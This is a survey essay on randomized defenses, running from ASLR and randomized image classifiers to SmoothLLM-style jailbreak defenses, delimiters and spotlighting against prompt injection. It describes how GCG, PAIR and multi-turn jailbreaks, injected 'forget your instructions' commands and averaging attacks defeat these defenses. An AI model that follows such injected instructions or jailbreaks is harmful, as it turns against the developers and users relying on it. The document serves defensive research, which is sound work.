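SQL injection is a harder case. The attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and a carelessly written application passes it to the database as part of its own command. Randomizing the server's addresses and scrambling its instructions doesn't prevent this, because the server's own code does the damage while running at the correct addresses. Adding entropy or using a new key for every request wouldn't help either.

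More randomization at this level can't stop the remaining attacks. An automatic defense has to preserve the program's normal behavior, so it can only change details that the program doesn't rely on. This stops attacks that depend on those details, but not attacks that work through the program's normal behavior. Simon Willison's panda poem came from an attack of the latter kind, because the model followed a request in ordinary language, as developers want it to.

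Defenders can instead randomize at a higher level. Evans and colleagues mention a defense against SQL injection that adds a random number to the application's SQL commands. An attacker who doesn't know the number cannot write a valid command. Putting random markers in a prompt closely resembles this defense, but SQL is a formal language, so software can reject every command that lacks the number. A language model has no rule that makes an instruction invalid when it lacks the right marker.

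### Coverage, unpredictability and timeliness

Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues (2014) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory turn these failures into three requirements in *On the Challenges of Effective Movement*. They divide the attack surface, the parts of a system that an attacker could use, into a moving part D and a static part S. They state the requirements using entropy, H, and mutual information, I(X;Y), the number of bits that knowing Y reveals about X.

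- Coverage: I(D;S) = 0, and S alone is not exploitable. The static part must neither give away the moving part nor be enough for an attack.
- Unpredictability: H(D) ≫ 0. The moving part must have too many possible states to guess.
- Timeliness: I(D at time t₀ + T; D at time τ) = 0 for every τ up to t₀, where T is the time an attack takes. Whatever the attacker has observed by t₀ must be useless when the attack completes.

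They found that ASLR and instruction-set randomization fell short on all three:

| Requirement | ASLR | Instruction-set randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The program's own code often stays in place | Some instructions remain unscrambled for compatibility |
| Unpredictability | 13 bits for the heap on 64-bit Linux | About 512 tries on average for a 32-bit key |
| Timeliness | The layout changes only when a program starts, and leaks happen while it runs | In one design, the key changes only when a developer recompiles the program |

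Moving only part of a system may provide no protection, because attackers who can use any of several code libraries will pick the one that doesn't move. For example, Blind ROP succeeded against MySQL, which drew a new layout after every crash but left one part in place. Hobson and colleagues considered poor timeliness the greatest flaw in existing defenses. Designers often changed the system on a timer without considering what an attacker could observe between changes, or how quickly the attacker could act on it.

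All three requirements depend on a threat model, a statement of which attacks the defense should stop. Hobson and colleagues count only executable code as the attack surface for ASLR, because ASLR is meant to stop attackers from reusing that code. By this standard, ASLR could meet every requirement perfectly and SQL injection would still work. The requirements measure how well a defense hides what it is meant to hide, but the designer first has to decide whether the attacks that matter depend on the hidden information. Long random strings placed around an email and changed with every request are unpredictable and timely, but their coverage is doubtful because the developer doesn't control the email's own words.

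### What defenders gained, and why little else caught on

Randomization is still useful despite these weaknesses. An attack that depends on absolute addresses no longer works unchanged on every machine, so the attacker has to find a leak or guess again on each target. *Moving Targets vs. Moving Adversaries* (Sadeghi, 2017) describes the ideal as forcing an attacker to craft a separate exploit for every user. Automated tools have cut the time needed for each exploit to seconds or minutes, but the attacker usually still needs a second bug that leaks memory.

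Guessing also leaves crashes that defenders can investigate, while AnC does not. Nginx logs every crash that Blind ROP causes, though Bittau and colleagues expect that the attack may be over before anyone reacts.

The leaks also led to better designs. After Snow and colleagues' attack, researchers built systems such as Readactor and ASLR-Guard, which try to keep attackers from reading a program's code or learning where it is. Sadeghi notes that this is hard in general and expects the arms race to continue. AnC weakens these designs because it can locate executed code without reading it.

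Hamlet and Lamb observed in *Dependency Graph Analysis and Moving Target Defense Selection* (2016) that more than ten years of research had produced only a few widely adopted moving-target defenses, most notably ASLR. They suspected that the others also disrupted things that users and administrators depend on. For example, changing a computer's network address unexpectedly may cause an attacker to lose track of it, but it also disrupts legitimate connections.

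Performance is another likely reason. Hobson and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a defense is less likely to spread if it slows a system by more than a few percent, and ASLR's slowdown is negligible. They add that a defense that only makes attacks less likely to succeed should slow a system less than one that rules them out. Existing tools could already make a C program completely memory-safe with an average slowdown of 116 percent, so a randomized defense that was just as slow would have no advantage.

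ASLR also requires little work from the people who use it. Ganz and Peisert (2017) point out in *ASLR* that later defenses are often less "turn-key" because developers must spend considerable time and effort to benefit from them. An operating system can apply basic ASLR to programs whose developers have never thought about it.

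## Randomized and rotating image classifiers, 2017 to 2023

An operating system can move a program in memory because the program works equally well at any address. A learned model has no addresses to shuffle, but a defender can randomize its input, its parameters or which model is used. Starting in 2017, researchers tried all three on image classifiers.

Researchers randomized image classifiers to stop adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows a photo of a king penguin that a classifier labels correctly. After a change to the pixels that people cannot see, the classifier labels it a chihuahua. Researchers usually limit how far the attacker may change each pixel, often to about 3 percent of the full brightness range. They report robust accuracy,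 the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

A white-box attacker finds these changes using the model's gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel affects the model's error. The attacker adjusts every pixel in the direction that increases the error, recalculates the gradient, and repeats. The resulting changes can fit one model and one image position so closely that they stop working if the model or the position is different. Shifting the image randomly might therefore be enough to stop them from working.

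### Random resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues enlarged each 299-by-299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then placed it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame. This gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position, or about 13.6 bits of entropy if all are equally likely. The classifier needed no retraining, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell by at most 2.7 percentage points.

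They tested the defense against attackers who knew different amounts about it. These are the results for one classifier, Inception-v3:

| What the attacker prepared for | Robust accuracy, strong iterative attack | Robust accuracy, single-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier without the defense | 96.9% | 52.4% |
| One fixed pattern | 97.4% | 51.8% |
| 21 patterns at once | 62.9% | 32.8% |

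Without the defense, the iterative attack reduced accuracy to zero, so the first two rows look excellent. The third row is less encouraging, because both attacks became much stronger when the attacker prepared for only 21 of the 12,528 patterns. Xie and colleagues recognized that an attacker who considered every pattern would be stronger still, but called this "computationally impossible". They combined the defense with adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples with the correct labels, and came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition.

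### Why averaging defeats the randomness

An attacker doesn't have to consider every pattern. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, assumed an attacker who knows the model and the defense but not the random draw, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. Such an attacker can look for a change that works on average over the defense's randomness. If t is a random transformation, x the image and f the classifier, then

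∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))].

The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, which an attacker can estimate from a small random sample of transformations. For a sample of k, the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. The error also depends on how much the gradients differ, not on how many transformations are possible. For a defense that randomly switched off parts of the network, Athalye and colleagues found that a sample of ten at each step was enough.

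Averaging reduced the robust accuracy of random resizing and padding from 32.8 percent to 0.0 percent. Athalye and colleagues counted an altered image as a success only if the classifier got it wrong in all ten trials, each with a new random pattern. The altered images therefore fooled the classifier under almost all of the patterns, and by Evans and colleagues' formula, more patterns of the same kind would not have helped the defense.

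Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker, through randomness or other means. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. The developers of one broken defense had called the attacker's ignorance of the random draw "particularly crucial". Adversarial training, which keeps nothing secret, still had 47 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

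### A barrage of transformations

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, responded with much more randomness. They applied many weak transformations to each image, such as added noise, swirling, zooming and JPEG compression, and randomly chose which ones to use, in what order and at what strengths. They reported up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work, even against an attack that averaged over the randomness.

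Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that this attack had been too weak. Some of the transformations have no usable gradient, so Raff and colleagues had trained small networks to imitate them and used those networks' gradients instead. The imitations were poor and could not, for example, reproduce cropping, which moves pixels farther than the small networks could reach. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defense and tested it on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. Robust accuracy was 52 percent under the original kind of attack and 25 percent when the attack used exact gradients wherever they existed.

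They then built the strongest defense of this type that they could, using only transformations with exact gradients. An attack that used ordinary averaging left it with 71 percent robust accuracy, so a wide enough variety of transformations makes the attacker's gradient estimate noisy. An attack designed to cope with that noise reduced robust accuracy to 6 percent.

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), which appeared a few months later, still describes the barrage as one of the few defenses to withstand attacks tailored to it. Sitawarin and colleagues could not get the original code or model, and they tested on Imagenette, a small subset of the data that Raff and colleagues used. But the drop from 52 to 25 percent came from correcting the attack alone, so the original figures are hard to rely on.

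### Rotating pools of models

A defender can also keep several models and vary which one classifies each input. In *MTDeep*, Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2017) proposed picking a network at random for each image, from a pool of three for handwritten digits or six for photographs. The attacker knows all the networks but not which one the defender will pick. The defender uses game theory to set each network's probability of being picked, assuming that the attacker will learn these probabilities and respond with the best available attack. On photographs, the pool had 42 percent robust accuracy, compared with about 20 percent for most of the networks alone.

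An input made to fool one model often fools others, and the pool would have done much better without this transfer. Sengupta and colleagues used attacks that add one fixed pattern of small changes to any image. The pattern made for the network VGG-F fooled that network on 93.7 percent of images. If it had fooled no other network, and the defender had chosen among the six with equal odds, it would have succeeded about 16 percent of the time. But it also fooled the other five on 46 to 74 percent of images, which raises the figure to about 65 percent. The odds they calculated for choosing a network excluded VGG-F, yet by their figures the pattern made for it did as much damage to the pool as any other.

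They measured the problem with a score called differential immunity. For each attack, they took the highest and lowest percentage of images on which it fooled any network in the pool, and calculated

(highest − lowest + 1) / (highest + 1).

The pool's score is the lowest value that any attack produces. An attack on one of the digit networks fooled that network 88.4 percent of the time and the least affected network 63.6 percent of the time, which gives a value of 0.29. The photograph pool scored 0.34. A score near 1 would mean that each attack had almost no effect on at least one network.

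Attacks transfer at least partly because models trained for the same task learn to rely on similar features. In *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, for example, Yang and Chen (2018) trained a spam filter of 100 decision trees, which could use 57 features of an email, such as how often it contains a dollar sign. Nine of the features appeared in at least 80 of the trees. A spammer who changes those nine features affects most of the filter, whichever trees it uses. To counter this, Yang and Chen spread the features more evenly among the trees before choosing trees at random.

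Address randomization doesn't have this problem, because knowing the correct address in one memory layout doesn't help an attacker find the correct address in another. But two classifiers trained to recognize penguins must both learn what penguins look like. An attacker can also target what models have in common. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) reports that adversarial examples made to fool four ordinary models at once also fooled eight defended models 82 percent of the time on average, although the attack did not take the defenses into account.

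*Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls a choice among three to six known models a "weak form" of moving target defense, because one image might fool them all. Later designs also replaced the models. For *Morphence-2.0*, Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022) made a pool of ten models by adding random noise to copies of one base model's parameters and retraining each copy on differently altered images. They also gave some copies adversarial training, and they replaced the whole pool after every 1,000 queries.

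The benefit depended heavily on the task. Amich and colleagues made adversarial examples by querying one pool, then tried the successful ones on later pools. About 13 percent of them still worked with handwritten digits, compared with about 79 percent with CIFAR-10.

Rashid and Such (2023) compared several rotating pools, including MTDeep and the original Morphence, in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*. They found that attackers could evade most of the pools and that an input that evaded detection once usually kept doing so. Researchers have continued to propose such pools. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) describes one that detects false measurements in electricity networks and updates its models periodically.

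### Trying the same image again

Fresh randomness can even help the attacker. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, considered an attacker who needs only one misclassification and can submit the same image many times. Suppose that a randomized classifier labels this image correctly with probability p on each try, and that the tries are independent. The probability that it is right on all N tries is

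p^N.

If p is 0.98, the probability that the classifier survives is 0.82 after 10 tries, 0.50 after 34, and 0.13 after 100. The attacker doesn't have to improve the image or learn anything from the failures.

If the defender draws the noise once and uses it for every query, the classifier gives the same image the same label every time, so resubmitting it achieves nothing. Over a large set of images with p = 0.98, both versions label about 98 percent correctly on the first try. After 100 tries, the fixed version is still right on about 98 percent, while the version that redraws the noise has been right every time on only about 13 percent. The loss comes entirely from images whose label changes with the noise. If the classifier were always right on 98 percent of the images and always wrong on the rest, fresh noise would do no harm.

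Redrawing a memory layout helps the defender slightly because it erases the attacker's progress. In Lucas and colleagues' model, the attacker makes no progress between tries, so a new draw only gives the attacker another chance to succeed.

They tested this on randomized smoothing, a defense that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Using 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, they calculated how often the vote would be wrong for different numbers of copies. For every number they tried, including the 100 copies in the published defense, repeatedly submitting the same image made the randomized version perform worse than the fixed one. This comparison covers only attackers who resubmit an identical image. An attacker who also varied the image could get different answers from the fixed version too.

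### Fresh noise against fixed noise

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether fresh noise helps against a white-box attacker who optimizes the image. They made fixed-noise versions of three published defenses that use random noise, then ran the same kind of attack on both versions of each.

For randomized smoothing, the fixed and random versions had nearly the same robust accuracy once each prediction used about five noisy copies of the image. The protection came from combining the predictions on those copies. The second defense adds noise and then uses a trained model to make the image look more like a normal one. Its fixed and random versions were also nearly identical.

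The third, DiffPure, adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise. The attacker's changes should disappear along with the noise. Here the fresh noise made a difference:

| Noise used by DiffPure | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| The same pattern every time | 67% |
| Two patterns in alternation | 83% |
| Fresh noise every time | 88% |

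Rotating among three noise patterns worked as well as fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the noise removal, since DiffPure kept 67 of its 88 points with one fixed pattern. The remaining 21 points are a large difference, but secrecy cannot explain them, because a choice among three patterns has less than 1.6 bits of entropy and is easy to guess. The variation may instead disrupt the attack's step-by-step search. If so, a better attack could shrink the gap, as happened with the barrage of transformations.

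Randomness also makes a defense harder to test. For fixed classifiers, Lucas and colleagues propose comparing a gradient-based attack with a point-by-point search of small regions around an image. On an undefended classifier, the gradient attack with ten restarts found every vulnerable image that any method found. On one defended classifier, it found 86 percent, while the point-by-point search found 95 percent. The defense left some adversarial examples in place but kept the gradient attack from finding them. They recommend that anyone who publishes a randomized defense also test a fixed version of it.

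### Attackers who rely on queries

Randomness is a better defense against an attacker who has no copy of the model. Such an attacker can submit slightly different images and use the model's answers to decide what to change next. If the answers vary at random, the attacker cannot easily tell whether a change helped. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge this benefit, and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) cites earlier work that identifies randomization as the most common reason such attacks fail.

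Amich and colleagues tested their rotating pool of models against a query-based attack on CIFAR-10. The pool had 70 to 75 percent robust accuracy, compared with 59 percent for a single adversarially trained model and 39 percent for the undefended model. The pool includes adversarially trained models and a detector that sends suspicious images to them, so rotation accounts for only part of the gain.

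An attacker can average out the randomness in a model's answers by sending more queries, and halving the remaining noise takes about four times as many. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense is no more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. That is right when the attacker runs a copy of the model on their own computer. When every query goes through the defender's server, the defender can charge for queries, limit them or look for suspicious patterns in them, so needing four times as many could matter.

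### What randomized smoothing guarantees

Randomized smoothing, in the form introduced by *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), also offers a mathematical guarantee, which none of the defenses broken by averaging had. When two images are nearly identical and enough random noise is added, noisy copies of one are hard to tell from noisy copies of the other, so any classifier must give each label a similar share of votes on both sets. If one label wins by a wide margin on the original image's noisy copies, it keeps its majority after any small enough change to the image.

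For each image, the margin of the vote and the strength of the noise determine a radius, and no change smaller than the radius can alter the winning label. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. Within the radius, the guarantee holds against every attack, including future ones, even if the attacker knows the model and the strength of the noise. The classifier estimates the vote from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. When the vote is too close, the classifier can decline to answer.

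The guarantee can hold even when the original label is wrong. It doesn't cover changes larger than the radius, even if they look harmless to a person. For example, moving a detailed picture sideways by one pixel can be a very large change by this measure.

The proof holds only if the attacker doesn't know the noise in advance. If the defender fixes the noise and the attacker knows it, the attacker can look for a change that works against those particular noisy copies. Lucas and colleagues found no practical loss from fixing the noise when they used at least five copies, and they left the gap between the proof and the experiments as an open question.

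Smoothing succeeds where random resizing failed because it still works when the attacker averages over the random choices. Its proof is about that average, and limits how much a small change to the input can affect it. This limit requires a way to measure the size of a change. Researchers began applying random edits to language models' prompts in 2023, but an attacker can replace every word of a prompt, so the change need not be small.

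## Random changes to prompts and settings against jailbreaks, 2023 to 2026

Some jailbreaks of language models depend on a string of odd characters that stops working when a few of the characters change. A defender who randomly changes characters in the prompt may therefore break the attack without knowing where the string is.

GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) is the best-known program for producing jailbreak strings. It uses a model's gradients to find a string that gets the model to comply with a harmful request. Each string looks like gibberish and takes about 256,000 queries to produce. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that randomly changing 10 percent of a string's characters could bring its success rate below 1 percent.

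### Copies and a vote

SmoothLLM turns this fragility into a defense:

1. Make several copies of the prompt, typically no more than 20.
2. Randomly change a small percentage of the characters in each copy, by inserting new ones, replacing scattered ones or replacing a continuous block. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defender doesn't know whether it contains an attack string.
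3. Run every copy through the model, and use an automated judge to decide whether each response is a jailbreak.
4. Take the majority verdict and return one of the responses that agree with it.

Without a defense, GCG succeeded 98 percent of the time on Vicuna and 51 percent on Llama 2, two open models from 2023. SmoothLLM reduced these rates to about 14 and 3 percent with two copies of the prompt, and to below 1 percent with more than six copies and enough scattered character replacements. Robey and colleagues also optimized strings against a simplified version of SmoothLLM, but these worked no better than ordinary GCG strings.

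The vote can help or hurt. Let α be the probability that one altered copy does not produce a jailbreak. With N copies, the defense succeeds if at least half of them produce none, which has the probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

If each randomly changed copy of a prompt independently has probability α = 0.8 of breaking the attack, the chance that at least half of ten copies break it is 99.4 percent. With α = 0.3, the chance is only 15 percent, so voting does worse than a single copy, which breaks the attack 30 percent of the time. The defense therefore relies on random changes breaking the attack most of the time.

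### What the guarantee assumes

To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack string is "k-unstable", meaning it fails exactly when k or more of its characters change. The average GCG prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, more than half of them in the attack string. Changing 10 percent of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the attack string. If five changes are enough to make the attack fail, nearly every copy will be harmless.

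This guarantee is much narrower than the one randomized smoothing gives for images, because it covers only attacks that are as fragile as the defender assumes.

Even GCG strings don't fully satisfy the assumption. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested it on small versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna and concluded that it "rarely holds in practice". As more characters changed, the attacks' success rate declined gradually and did not reach zero. In one fitted curve for Llama 2, about 10 percent of attacks survive ten changed characters, and the rate levels off at about 4 percent. They propose a weaker guarantee that allows a small share of attacks to survive k changes. The defender has to estimate that share by testing known attacks, so the guarantee does not cover an attack that behaves differently.

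### Requests in ordinary language

Many jailbreaks wrap the request in a role-play, a made-up scenario or a plausible excuse rather than adding an odd string, and a reader can still follow them after a few typing errors. An attack called PAIR uses one language model to write such prompts and revise them until the target complies. Robey and colleagues reported that SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29.

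Later defenses change the wording instead of the characters. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, paraphrase, summarize or otherwise rewrite each copy before the vote. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, make random edits first and then rewrite the damaged text. They compared the three defenses on both kinds of attack:

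| Model and defense | GCG success | PAIR success | Instruction-following accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, none | 95.2% | 98% | 38.1% |
| Vicuna, SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Vicuna, semantic smoothing | 2.2% | 22% | 35.4% |
| Vicuna, edit and rewrite | 0% | 20% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5, none | 19.4% | 32% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5, SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5, semantic smoothing | 2.4% | 14% | 56.2% |
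| Qwen2.5, edit and rewrite | 1.0% | 10% | 58.0% |

*Attacks prepared on the undefended model. For the two rewriting defenses, the rows give the version that learns which kind of rewriting to use.*

SmoothLLM stopped about nine in ten of the GCG attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on Vicuna, but fewer than half of the PAIR attacks. When Lin and colleagues ran PAIR directly against the defended models, its success rate under SmoothLLM rose to 60 percent on Vicuna and 28 percent on Qwen2.5. Rewriting the prompt did better against PAIR, perhaps because a paraphrase or summary can lose the details that made the request persuasive.

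Optimized strings are also easy to stop without randomness. A filter that rejects improbable text blocked every GCG string on both models in the table but hardly affected PAIR, which still succeeded 96 percent of the time on Vicuna.

SmoothLLM roughly halved the models' accuracy at following harmless instructions. Robey and colleagues had found that answering the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak avoids most of this loss, and Lin and colleagues' defense also answers the original prompt in that case. Every copy still takes computing time, and in one of Lin and colleagues' tests, ten copies took 7.7 seconds while one took 0.7.

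### Changes that weaken refusals

Random edits can also make a model more willing to comply. This may be because the model can understand forms of text that its safety training did not cover, which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call mismatched generalization in *Jailbroken*. A larger model doesn't solve this, because it may understand even more such forms. Wei and colleagues found disguised requests that GPT-4 could follow but GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, and GPT-4 refused them less reliably than plain requests. They argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still describes safety training as prone to overfitting to the patterns it covers.

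Scrambling a prompt may move it into one of these gaps. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, saw signs of this when they tested random retokenization, which leaves the text unchanged but randomly splits it into smaller tokens than usual. For example, "studying" might become "study" and "ing". On Vicuna, this defense reduced the success rate of optimized strings from 79 to 52 percent, but the success rate of harmful requests with no attack string rose from 6 to 11 percent. Jain and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to refuse normally tokenized requests and was worse at refusing the same words in pieces. Training on randomly split text might fix this, though they did not try it.

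They got better results with paraphrasing. When another model reworded the prompts, the attack success rate on Vicuna fell from 79 to 5 percent, about the same as for harmful requests with no attack string. An attacker with full access to the paraphrasing model could get it to reproduce an attack string, but the researchers expected this to be much harder without that access.

### Tests on newer models

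Most of these results come from models of 2023, which were much easier to jailbreak than their successors. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six newer open models with 100 ordinary-language jailbreaks, most of them from public sources. Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 refused all 100 without any defense. Almost all of the successes came from the other two:

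| Defense | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Average of all six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Semantic smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Random masking and refilling | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |

*Share of jailbreaks that succeeded.*

SmoothLLM didn't help on average, and Phi-4 complied more often when the defense was applied. Pratap and colleagues suspect that the random characters left the request intact but disturbed the surface patterns that trigger a refusal, which would be another case of mismatched generalization. The evidence that the defense made Phi-4 more compliant is weak. The increase is statistically significant taken alone (p ≈ 0.03), but it is the largest among 30 combinations of model and defense, and they did not correct for multiple comparisons.

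The clearest improvement came from a defense that hides 30 percent of the tokens at random, asks the model to fill the gaps, and votes on the results. It halved the jailbreak success rate on Granite, which is unlikely to be chance. The same defense seemed to make Phi-4 worse, so a developer would have to test it on each model.

Pratap and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the choice of defense, at least for attacks in a single message. When they spread harmful requests over four turns of a monitored conversation, even the four models that had refused every single-message attack complied, at rates from 5 percent for OLMo to 76 percent for DeepSeek. SmoothLLM failed under fairly easy conditions, since none of the attackers in this study adapted to a defense.

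### FlexLLM's changing settings

A defender can leave the prompt alone and randomize how the model answers it. *FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024) presents a moving-target defense for developers who use a model through an API and control little besides the system prompt and the decoding settings. Decoding settings determine how software picks each token from the model's probabilities. Temperature controls how strongly it favors likely tokens, top-k limits the choice to the k likeliest, and top-p limits it to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p.

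The defender first runs harmful requests under many combinations of settings and records which combinations lead to refusals. These results determine how likely the defense is to use each combination. For every request, the defense then draws a combination at random, along with a system prompt from a pool of versions that ChatGPT has reworded. The published algorithm makes a combination less likely if it led to refusals, which seems backwards for a defense against jailbreaks.

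The algorithm starts with 3,990 combinations, or about 12 bits of entropy if all are equally likely. Under Evans and colleagues' formula, an attack's chance of success depends on the share of combinations under which it works, so the attacker doesn't have to guess the current one. A persuasive request may work under many combinations.

Chen and colleagues tested five small models against the GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and DeepInception attacks. With the defense, the average success rate fell from 33 to 15 percent on Dolphin, an uncensored model, from 9 to 3 percent on Vicuna and from 3 to 1 percent on Llama 2. No attack had worked on Guanaco or Falcon even without the defense.

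The advertised reduction "from 74% to 0%" is misleading. The 74 percent is DeepInception's success rate on Dolphin under a different defense, retokenization. With no defense, the rate was 10 percent. Another table in the paper pairs the same four Dolphin results with different attacks and puts the zero next to AutoDAN, so it isn't clear which attack the defense stopped.

The 33 percent for undefended Dolphin also makes the defense look better, because it comes from attacks that searched for the decoding settings that worked best. In an application, the developer chooses those settings. Without that search, the average was 20 percent, so the defense's 15 percent is a much smaller improvement.

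Randomness seems to contribute little to the defense by Chen and colleagues. They compared randomly chosen decoding settings with a single fixed setting, without the rest of the defense. Attacks on Dolphin succeeded about half of the time either way, and results were also close on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco. Only Falcon did clearly better with random settings, with an attack success rate of 3.5 percent compared with 10.5 percent for the fixed setting. Most of the gain from the full defense therefore probably comes from choosing safer settings and system prompts. Keeping the best of them fixed might work just as well, and an attacker who resubmits the same prompt would not get a new draw each time.

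## Delimiters and marked text against prompt injection, 2022 to 2024

A defender who uses random edits against jailbreaks has to change the user's own message without knowing which parts matter. An indirect prompt injection arrives in outside text that the application itself fetched, so the application can identify that text and mark it before passing it to the model.

The simplest way to mark untrusted text is to enclose it in a fixed delimiter, such as three quotation marks. An attacker can copy the delimiter into the text, for example in an email, so that the email appears to end early and the rest looks like part of the developer's prompt.

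### Enclosing text in a random string

In *Random Sequence Enclosure*, a page of the online guide Learn Prompting, Schulhoff recommends putting the same random string before and after the user's input. His example is a prompt to translate the input into Spanish, with a note that random strings enclose it. An attacker who doesn't know the string cannot convincingly fake the end of the enclosed text.

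The string in the example has 13 capital letters. If software draws each letter at random, there are 26^13 possible strings, or about 61 bits of entropy, and a single guess has a 1 in 2.5 billion billion chance of being right. But the printed string looks hand-typed, and a developer who copies it from a public guide has no secret. Salesforce's developer guide, *Use Random Sequence Enclosures and Prompt Sandwiching*, is stricter, telling developers to generate the string with a secure random source, use a new one for every request, and explain it in the prompt.

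Schulhoff credits the idea to *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2022), which proposed that a second language model check each user's message before ChatGPT received it. The checking model had to read a possibly hostile message without obeying it. Armstrong and Gorman suggested random markers as a stopgap until developers could train models to keep instructions and user messages apart. Armstrong later proposed using fifteen new random characters for every check.

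The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes, who had already got past the checker, doubted in the comments that random markers would work with long prompts and the models of the time. She expected that an attacker who knew only roughly what the markers looked like could get the model to ignore them, but she offered no test of this.

### Two jobs of a marker

A marker must be impossible to forge, and it must get the model to treat the enclosed text as data. Barnes's doubt was about the second requirement. A random string is harder to guess and therefore harder to forge, but the model may still follow an instruction between two genuine markers.

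Schulhoff's page advises that longer strings "will likely be more effective", but it doesn't separate how hard a string is to guess from how much it influences the model. A string of 13 random letters is already far too hard to guess, so a fourteenth would help only if longer markers influenced the model more, and the page gives no evidence that they do.

Other designs, such as *StruQ* (2024), use software to keep reserved delimiters out of outside text and separately train the model to ignore instructions in that text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still describes the challenge as making labels "semantically effective rather than merely decorative".

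### What Willison's example can show

In May 2023, Simon Willison published an early example of a prompt injection that worked even though the delimiters were intact. He was criticizing a course that used three backticks as its delimiter. The defense seemed to work in the course's own demonstration, where the model's output mentioned the text's request for a poem but did not include one. Willison then got the model to write a poem about pandas, using a text that contained no backticks and only made the summary look finished.

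The example shows that an attack doesn't have to break out of the delimiters. It provides little evidence about whether better prompts would work, because the course's prompt was only a request to summarize the text between the backticks, with no direction to ignore instructions there. A clear warning or a more conspicuous marker might have worked.

### Spotlighting

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested both. Spotlighting is their name for changing outside text so that the model can recognize its origin more easily. The system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to obey anything in the text. The three forms look like this:

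| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Unmarked text | `The meeting has moved to Friday.` |
| Delimiting | `<<The meeting has moved to Friday.>>` |
| Datamarking | `The^meeting^has^moved^to^Friday.` |
| Encoding | `VGhlIG1lZXRpbmcgaGFzIG1vdmVkIHRvIEZyaWRheS4=` |

Delimiting marks only the beginning and end of the text, so an injected sentence in a long document may be thousands of tokens from the nearest marker. Datamarking replaces every space with a marker, which puts one beside nearly every word. The encoding in the last row is base64, a standard way to write any data using letters, digits and a few symbols. Capable models can read it without a separate decoding program.

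Hines and colleagues at Microsoft generated 1,000 documents containing variations on one attack, a command for the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. They tested three OpenAI models (text-davinci-003 and the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4) on summarizing documents and answering questions about them.

When GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote summaries without a defense, 50 to 60 percent of the attacks succeeded. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, and adding delimiters to the warning cut the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced the rate to 3.1 percent, and encoding reduced it to zero. On question answering, the same model's rate was 8.0 percent with datamarking and 1.8 percent with encoding. Datamarking also reduced text-davinci-003's rate on summaries from 40 percent to zero, and GPT-4's rate on questions was 1.0 percent.

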